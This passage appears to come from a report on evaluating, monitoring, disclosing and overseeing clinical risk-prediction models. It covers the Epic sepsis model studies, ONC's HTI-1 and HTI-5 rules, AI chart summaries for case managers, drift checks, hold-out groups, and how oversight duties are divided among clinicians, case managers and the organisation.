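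Many of the 843 patients were already getting antibiotics on time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of all those with sepsis. That is about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Fosset and colleagues give 7% as the share of sepsis cases that the model identified, apparently mistaking it for the model's sensitivity. They also blame drift, but Wong's data covered less than a year, which is too short to show a long decline. A performance figure is easy to misread when it appears without the two numbers used to calculate it.

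Part of the gap probably arose because Epic defined sepsis partly by billing codes, while Wong's team used clinical criteria. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, which is a fair point about the threshold. However, tuning the threshold can't raise the AUC, and a hospital that has to tune the model can't assume it will get the developer's results.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested the original model on about 77,000 stays at the same health system. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score during a stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected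 sepsis.

A model with these weaknesses may still help in the right workflow. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists also saw alerts from Epic's model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. The trial took place in one emergency department, where a pharmacist could act on an alert straight away, so it provides little evidence about wards where no pharmacist can do so.

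Epic revised the model in 2022. Ross reported in STAT that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results therefore come from a version Epic has since replaced. A hospital installing a newer version needs results for that version, preferably from its own wards.

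### Labels and the right to look behind a recommendation

Duke University Hospital tried to put the main facts about its Sepsis Watch model on one page. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting "Model Facts" label. It lists the outcome the model predicts, its intended patients, where and when the training data came from, how well the model performed, how to use it, and when not to. One warning is that the model may be inaccurate for patients outside its target group, which was mainly adults who weren't in intensive care.

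The label's main strength is that it includes results from Duke's own patients. Another hospital could copy the format but would have to replace the numbers with its own. The paper proposes a design and doesn't test whether nurses or doctors make better decisions when they have the label.

US medical device law exempts some decision support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. To meet this condition, the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the logic, and the data and studies behind the software. The agency doubts that professionals have time for such a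 review when decisions are urgent, so a monthly care management list could meet the condition more easily than an alert that a patient is deteriorating. The revision also eased the FDA's position on some software that offers only one recommendation, which may let more tools reach users without the agency's review.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation works best when a professional can reach the same conclusion herself. If software recommends a blood test because a patient takes a certain medicine, a nurse can check the prescription and the clinical guideline. With a risk score, she can confirm that Ruth has heart failure and has been to the emergency department twice, but she can't tell from Ruth's chart whether the risk is 16% or 30%. The basis for the score also includes studies of the model's performance, which a nurse can't repeat herself.

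### The federal disclosure rule

For almost two years, another federal rule let some users look up that kind of evidence. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid, so vendors have a strong reason to meet ONC's conditions.

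Under a rule called HTI-1, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to include 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on a health technology blog, lists what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
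- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

The rule covered any technology that supports decisions using models that learn relationships from training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). That is broad enough to include a care management risk score. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty to supply the information applied to tools that came as part of certified software. If an insurer sent a clinic a list from its own model, the care managers might have no source attributes to consult.

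Care managers couldn't necessarily open the attributes in other cases either. The rule required access for "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could give access to its analysts but not to the nurses who reviewed the list. The attributes included the tool's validity in local data, which reviewers most need, but developers could mark that field as unavailable. A developer could therefore comply fully without giving anyone at the hospital a local positive predictive value.

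ONC has now abolished the requirement. It proposed this in December 2025 as part of a larger set of cuts, HTI-5, and received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support rules as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC dropped many of the other proposed cuts, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but went ahead with this one. It released the final rule on 26 October 2026. From 28 December, developers no longer have to supply source attributes or carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

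Vendors may keep providing the information voluntarily, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will have to require it in the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 attributes at purchase and with every update. Large health systems can probably insist on this more easily than small clinics. ONC expects developers to spend what they save on innovation instead of lowering their prices, so hospitals that take on more of the checking can't rely on a discount to pay for it. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

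Organisations can also learn about a tool from their own review records. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatment requests. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. The software may have passed uncertain cases to a person, so the clinicians' approvals don't give its error rate. But a clinician who knows how many were approved on review has good reason to read each unapproved request with an open mind.

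### Whether staff read the information

ONC justified the change partly by saying that clinicians weren't using the information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* traces this claim to developers, who reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers can tell how often people open a page in their software, but they also had to pay for compliance, so an independent count would be more convincing.

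The claim is still believable, because a nurse with 80 cases to review won't open a page of 31 items for each one, and the items don't change from one patient to the next. Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl (2023) warned ONC before it adopted HTI-1 that a fixed list of attributes could overload clinicians and produce unhelpful information supplied only to meet the requirement. They recommended trying the attributes in real hospitals first. AMIA, the association for health informatics professionals, asked ONC that year how it planned to measure the effect on clinicians.

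Information about a model can be useful even though few people read it at the bedside, because one analyst who reads it before a purchase can protect thousands of patients. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed removing this information, and some said that its real readers were the hospital teams that oversee AI tools, buy them and check their safety. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from an association for people who manage health records, describes the information as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

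Page views also don't measure whether people understood what they read. Someone may see a high accuracy figure and wrongly conclude that the model finds most of the patients who will go into hospital. To learn whether a label helps, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the reviewers and compare how well the two halves recognise wrong scores. The Jabbour experiment tested explanations of individual predictions this way, and similar trials of performance information would cost little to run on closed cases.

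### AI summaries of the chart

Some reviewers now use AI to read the chart as well. Sentara Health, which has 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, worked with Regard to adapt Regard's chart-review software for case managers. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes two ready-made prompts. One summarises the patient's history, risk factors and current condition for the first assessment. The other, which case managers asked for during the pilot, summarises changes over the last 24 hours. Staff can also type their own questions.

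Each summary has citations that a case manager can click to check the summary against the original data. If the summary lists a fall last week, she can open the note and find out whether the patient fell or was only at risk of falling.

Citations don't help a case manager find what the summary left out. Suppose a chart contains 20 facts that should affect a discharge plan, and the summary includes 16 of them. The case manager checks all 16 citations, and they are correct. She has no reason to suspect that four facts are missing, perhaps including a note that the daughter who was going to look after the patient has broken her hip. Checking citations can reveal errors in what the summary includes but not what it omits, just as following up only the flagged patients on a risk list can reveal false alarms but not the patients the software missed.

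The time window could also cause omissions. Case managers use the 24-hour prompt most on Mondays, to catch up before they plan discharges. If the prompt covers exactly 24 hours, a summary created at 8 a.m. on Monday would start at 8 a.m. on Sunday and miss a patient's confusion on Saturday night. Showing the start time at the top of the summary would make the gap easier to notice.

Sentara has published results on use and productivity. About 250 hospital case managers have had the tool since summer 2026, and more than 90% use it regularly. In a small outpatient pilot, the number of patients under management rose by nearly 20% between April and June, then fell back towards its earlier level after Sentara withdrew access. This suggests that the tool saved time, but it isn't evidence that the summaries were complete. Sentara is still evaluating the effects on patients.

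Saving time can also make omissions harder to catch. Sentara has struggled to hire enough case managers and wants its current staff to reach more patients. If case managers take on more cases because summaries are quick to read, they will have less time to check each patient's full chart, even when something seems odd.

An organisation can measure omissions by having experienced case managers read a sample of charts without the summaries, list everything that would affect the plan, and then compare their lists with the summaries. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if they find no serious omissions in 50 charts, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

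Checking a risk score against a summary can also mislead, because both may draw on the same record. If a hospital stay elsewhere never reached Ruth's record, the model will underestimate her risk and the summary will omit the stay. The two will agree, which may wrongly reassure her care manager. Calling Ruth would be a better check.

### A one-page display for care managers

A care manager needs to know how often the list is right about local patients, which patients it tends to miss, and what information she might have that the model lacks, but she doesn't need all 31 attributes. The page below uses the invented population of 10,000 and assumes a threshold of 20%.

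| About this list | Results for our own patients |
|---|---|
| What the score predicts | A hospital admission in the next 12 months. It does not predict who will benefit from care management. |
| Where these results come from | 10,000 patients scored in September 2025 and followed until the end of August 2026, using version 3 of the model |
| How many flagged patients went into hospital (PPV) | 170 of 500, or 34% (likely range 30% to 38%) |
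| How many admitted patients were on the list (sensitivity) | 170 of 1,000, or 17%. The other 830 were not on the list. |
| Are scores of 20% to 39% about right? (calibration) | A little high. The average score was 27%, and 66 of 300 patients (22%) went into hospital. |
| Are scores of 40% or more about right? (calibration) | Yes. The average score was 53%, and 104 of 200 patients (52%) went into hospital. |
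| Patients who joined us in the past year | The list included 10 of the 180 who went into hospital (6%), compared with 160 of 820 longer-standing patients (20%). |
| Black and White patients | Flagged Black patients had an average of 4.6 chronic conditions, and flagged White patients had 3.9. |
| Age of today's data | Clinic records up to last night; insurance claims up to 31 July |
| What the model may not know | Addiction treatment, recent care at other hospitals, care a patient put off because of cost, housing, help at home |
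| If you disagree with a score | Change the tier and give a short reason. Refer patients who are not on the list. Call the analytics team if several scores look wrong. |

The page shows counts before percentages so that a care manager can picture the patients and see when a figure is based on very few of them. It leaves out PPV for new patients because the model flagged only 40 of them. Ten of those 40 went into hospital, so the likely range for PPV would be 14% to 40%. The model's sensitivity for new patients is more useful because it gives the care manager a reason to look beyond the list when a new patient seems unwell.

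The row on Black and White patients compares how sick they are because PPV alone could hide the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. A care manager who sees a difference can raise it with the people who set the threshold, and can refer Black patients who have several serious conditions but score just below the threshold.

Results for a one-year outcome always describe risk scores that are at least a year old, because the analytics team can't finish counting admissions until then. The team may have updated the model in the meantime, so the page should show which version the results are for and include a warning if staff are now using a different one.

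Before giving the page to everyone, the organisation should test it with a few care managers by asking them how many of every 100 people on the list will go into hospital, and how many of every 100 people who go into hospital were on the list. The correct answers are 34 and 17. If several care managers say that most admitted patients were on the list, the analytics team needs to rewrite the page.

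## Monitoring the model and stopping it

An analytics team with results for 10,000 patients can often tell that a model has got worse when a care manager with 40 patients can't. The team has to look for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and then work out whether the model is at fault.

### Why performance changes

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of drift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour. Some of these changes happen overnight. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a study of insurance claims from 18 million American adults around the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common, although the switch changed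 nobody's health. A care management model that uses diagnosis codes could have started giving many patients the wrong score that day.

Other drift is slow. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that an unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its calibration error nearly quadrupled. A team that monitored only the AUC would have underestimated how much the model had worsened.

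Not every model drifts this much. SPARRA scores, which GPs can look up, predict each Scottish resident's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant loss of accuracy when it was used to calculate new scores up to May 2017. Scores that were calculated once and never refreshed did become less accurate. A programme should therefore recalculate its scores often, but it needs to retrain the model only when there is evidence of a problem.

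### Six checks

There are no agreed limits for deciding when a change is serious. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that most recommended monitoring, but that action thresholds and responses were poorly standardised. The limits below are starting points for the invented population of 10,000, in which the model flags 500 patients.

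| Check | What the team compares | How often | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input completeness | Share of patients with a recent claim, prescription and test result, against the past three months | Before each list goes out | A share falls by 5 percentage points |
| Alert volume | Number of patients above the threshold, against the past year | Monthly for care management, daily for ward alerts | Fewer than 450 patients or more than 550 |
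| Calibration | Actual admissions against predicted admissions, in each band of scores | Every three months, using the latest full year of outcomes | Actual admissions are at least 20% above or below the prediction |
| Sensitivity | Share of admitted patients who were on the list | Every three months, using the same year | It falls from 17% to 14% |
| Subgroup results | Calibration, sensitivity and number of illnesses at the same score, by race, age, language and insurer | Every six months | One group's sensitivity is less than half the overall figure, or one group is clearly sicker at the same score |
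| Overrides | Rate, direction and reasons, by clinic | Monthly | The rate doubles, or several reviewers give the same unexpected reason |

Input completeness and alert volume are the most useful measures for catching sudden faults, because the team doesn't have to wait a year to see who goes into hospital. A programme that always selects the 500 highest-scoring patients can't use alert volume, since the number never changes. It should track the score of the 500th patient instead.

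With ten subgroups, this schedule involves more than 60 comparisons a year. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would get about three false alarms a year. The team should therefore check whether a surprising result recurs in new data before retraining the model, unless the fault is obvious or waiting could harm patients.

A real change in the numbers may also have nothing to do with the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome. In February 2021, that number rose to 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the number for the original group was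 22. Monitoring reports should therefore state which patients the model scored.

### When good care makes the model look worse

If the 500 flagged patients have an average hospital admission risk of 34%, 170 of them would be admitted without extra help. If care management prevents a fifth of those admissions, it prevents 34.

| | Without care management | With care management |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients admitted | 170 of 500 | 136 of 500 |
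| Observed PPV | 34% | 27% |
| Unflagged patients admitted | 830 of 9,500 | 830 of 9,500 |
| Observed sensitivity | 17% | 14% |

The model is as good as before, but its PPV has fallen by 7 percentage points, and both the calibration and sensitivity checks would trigger action. An organisation that took these results as evidence that the model had got worse might replace a good model, even though effective care management caused the change.

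Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model's alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, observed PPV was about 65% below its true value. The gap will usually be smaller in real programmes, because many flagged patients never get any help. If care managers reached only 31% of the 500, the same share that Waymark's teams reached, and prevented a fifth of admissions among those patients, observed PPV would be about 32%. Good care couldn't explain a fall to 27% in that programme, so the team would have to look for another cause.

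The distortion can also hide a real decline. Suppose the model's true PPV falls from 34% to 30% just as staff shortages halt care management. Observed PPV would rise from 27% to 30%, and the model would seem to have improved.

Acting on a score can also make it look more accurate than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that hospitals may be more willing to readmit emergency patients who already have a high predicted risk of readmission. GPs may have done something similar in the PRISM trial. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate after launch while their use harms patients. For example, if an insurer ended every nursing-home stay on the date a tool projected, the projections would match the actual stays even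 when patients needed to stay longer.

Retraining on these outcomes builds the distortion into the next version of the model. Suppose patients like Ruth have a 24% risk, the threshold is 20%, and care management lowers their risk to 19%. A model retrained on their outcomes would give them a score of 19%, and they would drop off the list. They would lose their care manager, and their risk would go back up to 24%.

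### Estimating risk without the programme

To judge the model fairly, the team needs to know how many flagged patients would have gone into hospital without help. The most direct way to find out is to hold out a group of patients whose scores the software calculates but doesn't show to staff. These patients can still get care management if a doctor refers them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the group.

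| Whose scores stay hidden | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | They represent all patients | Nobody asked them |
| All patients at randomly chosen clinics | Staff treat all their patients the same way | A patient's care depends on where she lives, and the clinics may be unusual |
| Volunteers | They have agreed to it | They differ from other patients, and there may be too few |

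The ethical objection to a held-out group is that the organisation withholds information it believes could help the patients in it. Chislett and colleagues say that holding out even volunteers may be unjustifiable if they could come to serious harm, so consent doesn't fully answer the objection. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that it is often unethical not to have a held-out group, because without one, errors from bad updates affect everybody, whereas a held-out group limits the harm to a few people.

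Their argument is strongest for large populations. Under their assumptions, the total cost of this approach grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the cost, or half as much per person. In a small programme, holding out patients may harm them and reveal almost nothing. A programme that held out 50 of its 500 flagged patients could expect about three extra admissions. If 17 of the 50 were admitted, the 95% interval for PPV would run from 22% to 48%, too wide to distinguish 34% from 27%. Estimating PPV to within 5 percentage points would require holding out about 350 patients, which would lead to about 24 extra admissions if care management works as well as assumed.

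The objection is weaker in care management because places are scarce. Suppose 800 patients are above the threshold and the programme has 500 places. It could give 450 places to the patients with the highest scores and fill the other 50 by lottery from the remaining 350. It would still help 500 people, and the 300 who lost the lottery would show what happens without the programme. The results would apply only to the lower part of the list, but all the patients with the highest scores would get help. A sepsis alert has no shortage of places, and harm can come within hours. Once there is good evidence that such an alert saves lives, hiding it at random is very hard to defend.

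A staggered rollout, as in the PRISM and UCLA trials, avoids withholding the programme permanently. It provides a comparison only until the last clinic starts, but an organisation can repeat the staggered rollout for each new version of the model.

The team can also compare patients on either side of the 20% threshold. Suppose patients just below it have an average predicted risk of 19%, and 19% of them go into hospital. Those just above it have an average predicted risk of 21%, but only 17% go into hospital. This suggests that the model is well calibrated near the threshold and that care management prevents about a fifth of admissions there. The comparison doesn't require withholding care management from anyone, but reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,500 patients on each side. It also provides little information about patients with much higher scores, and is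 less reliable if reviewers often move people across the threshold.

If none of this is possible, the team can estimate how many admissions the programme prevented and add them back. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction of this kind, which here gives:

27.2% + (34 prevented admissions / 500 flagged patients) = 34%

This correction has been tested only in simulations, and it depends on knowing how well the programme works. If the team wrongly assumed that care management prevents 10% of admissions, it would estimate the true PPV at 30%. If it assumed 30%, it would estimate the PPV at 39%. The team should report the range instead of a single corrected figure.

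The admission rate among unflagged patients is a simpler warning sign, because the programme hardly affects them. If it rises from 8.7% to 11% when the model predicted no increase, care management can't be the reason.

### What override reasons can reveal

Davis and colleagues point out that staff sometimes notice a fault before the routine checks detect it. Suppose care managers normally move about ten patients a month to a higher tier, for various reasons. In March they move 24, 15 of them because the patient takes insulin or heart medicine that the software doesn't list. Eleven of those 15 have the same insurer. An analyst who reads the reasons will know to check that insurer's prescription data, whereas the override rate alone would show only that something had changed.

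If most of the 24 changes had instead come from one new reviewer, the analyst should talk to her before investigating the model. If reviewers at every clinic kept moving people up because they lived alone, the model would probably be working as designed but lack information about help at home. For the analyst to see such patterns, the log needs a short free-text reason for each change, because a menu can include only the problems its designers thought of.

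A model retrained on the log to predict reviewers' tier choices would copy their mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have the same risk, and half of them need an interpreter. Reviewers remove 20 of those 50 from the list because phone calls are difficult, but only five of the other 50. A model trained on these decisions would predict a 60% chance of staying on the list for patients who need an interpreter and 90% for the rest. Even without a language field, it could infer the difference from missed appointments or addresses. Patients who need an interpreter would then get lower scores, and many would never reach a reviewer who might have kept them.

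Enrolment would have the same problem as a label. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, enrolled patients were no sicker than randomly chosen patients with similar scores, so a model trained to predict enrolment would have learned little about who needed help. It is better to use overrides to find missing data and choose cases to investigate, and to keep training the model on an outcome that reviewers don't decide.

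### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from its Epic sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch the model off three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, but the model had performed poorly there even before the pandemic.

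Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

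Part of this increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer healthy patients on the wards. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14%. The 410 alerts a day above that level were extra work for staff.

The two accounts differ on what was wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, call the alerts spurious and say COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill people. The hospital still had good reason to stop the alerts, because responses designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19 and nurses had little time.

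A check on alert volume might have given earlier warning. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the 24 hospitals together had between 863 and 983 alerts a day. Two weeks later they had 1,042 a day, and a week after that, 1,363. A monitor set to flag counts outside the earlier range would have raised an alarm about a week before the big increase. This is easy to see in hindsight, and the pattern at Michigan alone may have been less clear. Neither paper describes what replaced the alerts or how the hospital decided whether to bring them back.

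### Suspending a care management model

The missing prescriptions in the earlier example show how a planned suspension could work:

1. **Noticing the fault.** On 4 March, care managers start reporting medicines that the software doesn't list. The list has also shrunk from 500 patients to 410, below the limit of 450. The analyst finds that the insurer changed its file format on 1 March, and that the model has been treating missing prescriptions as no prescriptions.
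2. **Pausing the model.** The person on call for the programme withdraws the March list the same day and tells every clinic why.
3. **Using a fallback.** Care managers go back to the February list. Doctors keep referring patients, and anyone with two recent emergency visits gets a review.
4. **Testing the repair.** The analyst fixes the data feed, recalculates the March scores and compares them with February's. For one monthly cycle, the model runs silently, so the team can see the results but care managers can't.
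5. **Bringing it back.** Someone who didn't make the repair approves the restart. The team explains to care managers what went wrong and which dates it affected, and they contact patients whom the faulty list left out.

The input check should have caught this before the March list went out. It is still worth planning for the possibility that it doesn't.

One person should be able to pause a monthly list without waiting for a committee, because a mistaken pause of a few days does little harm. Restarting the list requires more care. Pausing a hospital deterioration alert is a harder decision, since the ward could lose a warning that works. The person who makes that decision needs to be available at night and to know what staff will do without the alert.

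The fallback also depends on how quickly scores go out of date. Liley and colleagues found that old scores still predicted emergency admissions reasonably well two to three years later, so using February's list for another month should do little harm. An old score is useless on a ward, where patients can deteriorate within hours, so staff would have to rely on vital signs and ordinary emergency calls, which Kaiser kept in place during its pilot.

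A hospital may not be able to repair a model it bought. According to Davis and colleagues, some licences don't allow customers to recalibrate or retrain a model, so the hospital may only be able to pause it and report the problem to the vendor. They also say that staff may need more than an on-screen banner when a paused model returns. Care managers who reported the fault will want to know whether it was fixed.

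Some models should be retired even though they still work. Scotland used version 3 of SPARRA every month from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. When Liley and colleagues compared it with version 4, the 50,000 patients with the highest scores under version 4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the top 50,000 under version 3. Comparing version 3 with its own past results could not have revealed this. An organisation should occasionally test its model against alternatives, including a simple rule such as selecting patients with two emergency visits in a year.

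### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

The 2024 results look much better, but they include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. ONC reported in September 2025 that 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy, 74% had tested them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. The next table shows how many had checked all or most of their models.

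| Type of local check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% |

Testing became more thorough, but by much less than comparing 61% with 82% suggests. The survey also relies on hospitals' own reports and doesn't measure how good the checks were. A hospital that looked at its model once after launch could count that as monitoring. About 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for bias, although the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its health IT.

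Hospitals with more money and technical support seem more likely to test their models. Nong's team found more local testing at hospitals with higher operating margins and at those in a health system. Hospitals that built their own models also tested more than those using models from their record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In ONC's 2024 figures, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For monitoring, the figures were 62% and 38%.

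Small hospitals also have too few patients to get clear results. A hospital that flags 50 people a year has the same wide margin of error as the held-out group of 50, even if it has a good analyst. Davis and colleagues suggest that such hospitals could pool their data through health information exchanges, which share records between organisations. Pooling would help with rare outcomes and small subgroups, but each hospital would still have to check its own data feeds.

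Hospitals may give less attention to models for outpatient care, such as those that produce care management lists, than to models for inpatients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 79% of hospitals with models used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, but that hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than those for clinical care. It suggests that hospitals may see them as administrative and therefore less risky.

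## Dividing oversight among clinicians, case managers and the organisation

Health systems often promise "human oversight" of a risk score without saying who will provide it. The phrase covers at least three duties: judging an individual patient's case, running the review process, and being accountable for the model. One person can rarely do all three, because they require different knowledge, authority, time and data.

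Suppose Ruth finished care management in the spring, and the model now gives her a 9% risk of hospital admission, below her programme's 20% threshold. In October she phones her old care manager to ask about transport. She mentions that she has been sleeping in an armchair because she can't breathe lying down, which in someone with heart failure can mean fluid is building up in the lungs. She also spent two nights in hospital while visiting her sister in another state. The care manager thinks Ruth is in danger.

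Someone has to decide today whether Ruth needs a doctor, and soon afterwards whether she gets a place in the programme. A manager has to make sure both decisions are made even if the care manager goes on leave tomorrow. The organisation has to find out whether the model is missing other patients' out-of-state hospital stays.

| Duty | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one patient's case | The patient's health, home and wishes; what the programme can offer | Change the tier, enrol the patient, call in a doctor | Up to an hour per patient, sometimes the same day | The score and its reasons, the full chart, a conversation with the patient |
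| Running the review process | How the clinics work and how busy staff are | Assign cases, set deadlines, move staff | Several hours a week | Cases waiting, overrides, missed deadlines, what happened to patients afterwards |
| Answering for the model | Statistics, medicine, law and contracts | Choose the label and threshold; buy, change or suspend the model | Regular meetings, and someone on call | Results for everyone scored, including patients below the threshold |

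Merging these duties leaves gaps. If a health system makes its nurses responsible for overseeing the model, they have to answer for a label and threshold they didn't choose and can't change. If it leaves all oversight to a committee, nobody has a clear duty to phone Ruth's doctor.

Separating the duties also clarifies the debate over whether people should be involved at all. Advisory Board (2026) describes an argument in the medical journal JAMA that autonomous AI may soon outperform doctors working with AI, and that human involvement can make results worse. This may prove true for some tasks. In the Oregon study, practices that reviewed their scores predicted hospital admissions less well than Medicare's standard formula did. But the argument is only about judging cases, and a health system that let software choose every patient would still need people to run the programme and answer for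 the results. The Advisory Board writer responds by recalling times when they trusted instinct over the data and were right, but people may forget the times when their instinct was wrong.

### Who decides about Ruth

Ruth's breathlessness clearly needs her treating clinician, who can examine her, change her medicines and order tests, and is already responsible for her medical care. The clinician could also decide whether Ruth gets a place in care management, but that decision doesn't require those powers, and the clinician may be fully booked and not know how many places are free. If the care manager had to wait for the clinician's approval, Ruth could wait a week for help that required no medical decision, such as a lift to the clinic.

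Some practices that Dorr and colleagues describe let only doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants adjust risk scores, while others let the whole care team do so. Only four practices in the study adjudicated scores, too few to show which rule works better.

Doctors can find patients like Ruth if someone asks them to look. In *The relationship between health literacy and patient activation among frequent users*, family doctors received a computerised list of their patients who had been to hospital or an emergency department at least three times in a year. They chose 323 people from the list for case management and suggested another 81 who often used their clinics, so one in five of the names came from outside the list. The study was about health literacy, so it didn't test whether the doctors had chosen well.

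The care manager could instead decide within a written protocol and escalate what she can't handle. For Ruth's programme, the protocol might include these rules:

- **Urgent symptoms:** phone the clinician on duty immediately, or emergency services, whatever the score.
- **A low score that seems wrong:** move the patient up, offer her a place and record a short reason.
- **No free place, or a disagreement with the doctor:** ask the medical director, who decides within two working days.

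Under these rules, Ruth speaks to a clinician today and can have a care manager tomorrow. The main objection is that a protocol covers only the situations its writers anticipated. The care manager also has a personal stake in the decision, because every patient she adds increases her workload. But if she adds patients too freely, she uses up places that others need.

Reserving some places for staff referrals would help. If the programme has 500 places and patients stay for six months, reserving 100 allows about 17 referrals a month. Each care manager in a team of ten could then add one or two patients a month without displacing anyone on the model's list. UW Health planned to fill the same share of places, 20%, through primary care referrals.

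Moving a patient down the list needs more caution than moving one up, because a patient who never gets a call can't complain. The programme could let a care manager add patients on her own but require a second opinion before she removes someone for clinical reasons. UnitedHealth Group describes a similar rule for its case managers' decisions on nursing-home care.

A multidisciplinary team would know more than either the doctor or the care manager. A pharmacist might notice that Ruth has been skipping her water tablets, and a social worker might ask why she needs transport. This arrangement suits patients for whom a wrong decision in either direction could be dangerous, such as those on opioids, for whom the VHA uses it. But if Ruth calls on Wednesday and the team meets on Tuesdays, she waits six days. Five people spending ten minutes on each of 500 flagged patients would also use more than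 400 hours of staff time.

A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association in April 2026 would recommend regular doctor-led meetings to review outcomes for "all patients whose care involved" AI recommendations. For a care management model, that could mean every patient it scores. Even at one minute each, reviewing 10,000 patients would take a doctor 167 hours. A team would do better to discuss patients on whom the care manager and doctor disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. It should also name one member to carry out each decision, because otherwise each member may assume that another has phoned the patient.

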